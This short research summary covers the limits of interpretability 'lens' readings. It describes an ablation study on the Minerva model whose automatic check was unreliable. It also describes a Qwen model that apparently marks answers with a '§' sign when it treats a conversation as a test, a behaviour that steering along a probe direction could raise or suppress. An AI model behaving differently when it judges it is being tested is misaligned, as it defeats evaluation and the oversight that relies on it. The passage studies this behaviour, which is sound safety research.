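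Later studies show that confirming a lens reading can be difficult. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (September 2026) followed its J-lens readings of the Minerva model by ablating the "false" direction on 25 prompts, 18 of them of one type. The automatic check was unreliable and sometimes counted an answer as corrected when it had already been right or had become worse. The ablation also damaged three of the 25 responses. The study concludes that the lens is more useful for reading than for intervening.

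A successful intervention does not validate a reading either, as the Qwen model with the "§" sign shows. One probe direction came from the difference between prompts that described a test and prompts that described real use. On a set of real user conversations, readings along this direction predicted the sign no better than guessing, with a score of 0.477. Steering towards "test" raised the share of answers with the sign from 15% to 38%, and steering the other way cut it to 1%. Steering along the direction could therefore change whether the model treated a conversation as a test, even though normal readings along it did not reveal when the model was doing so.
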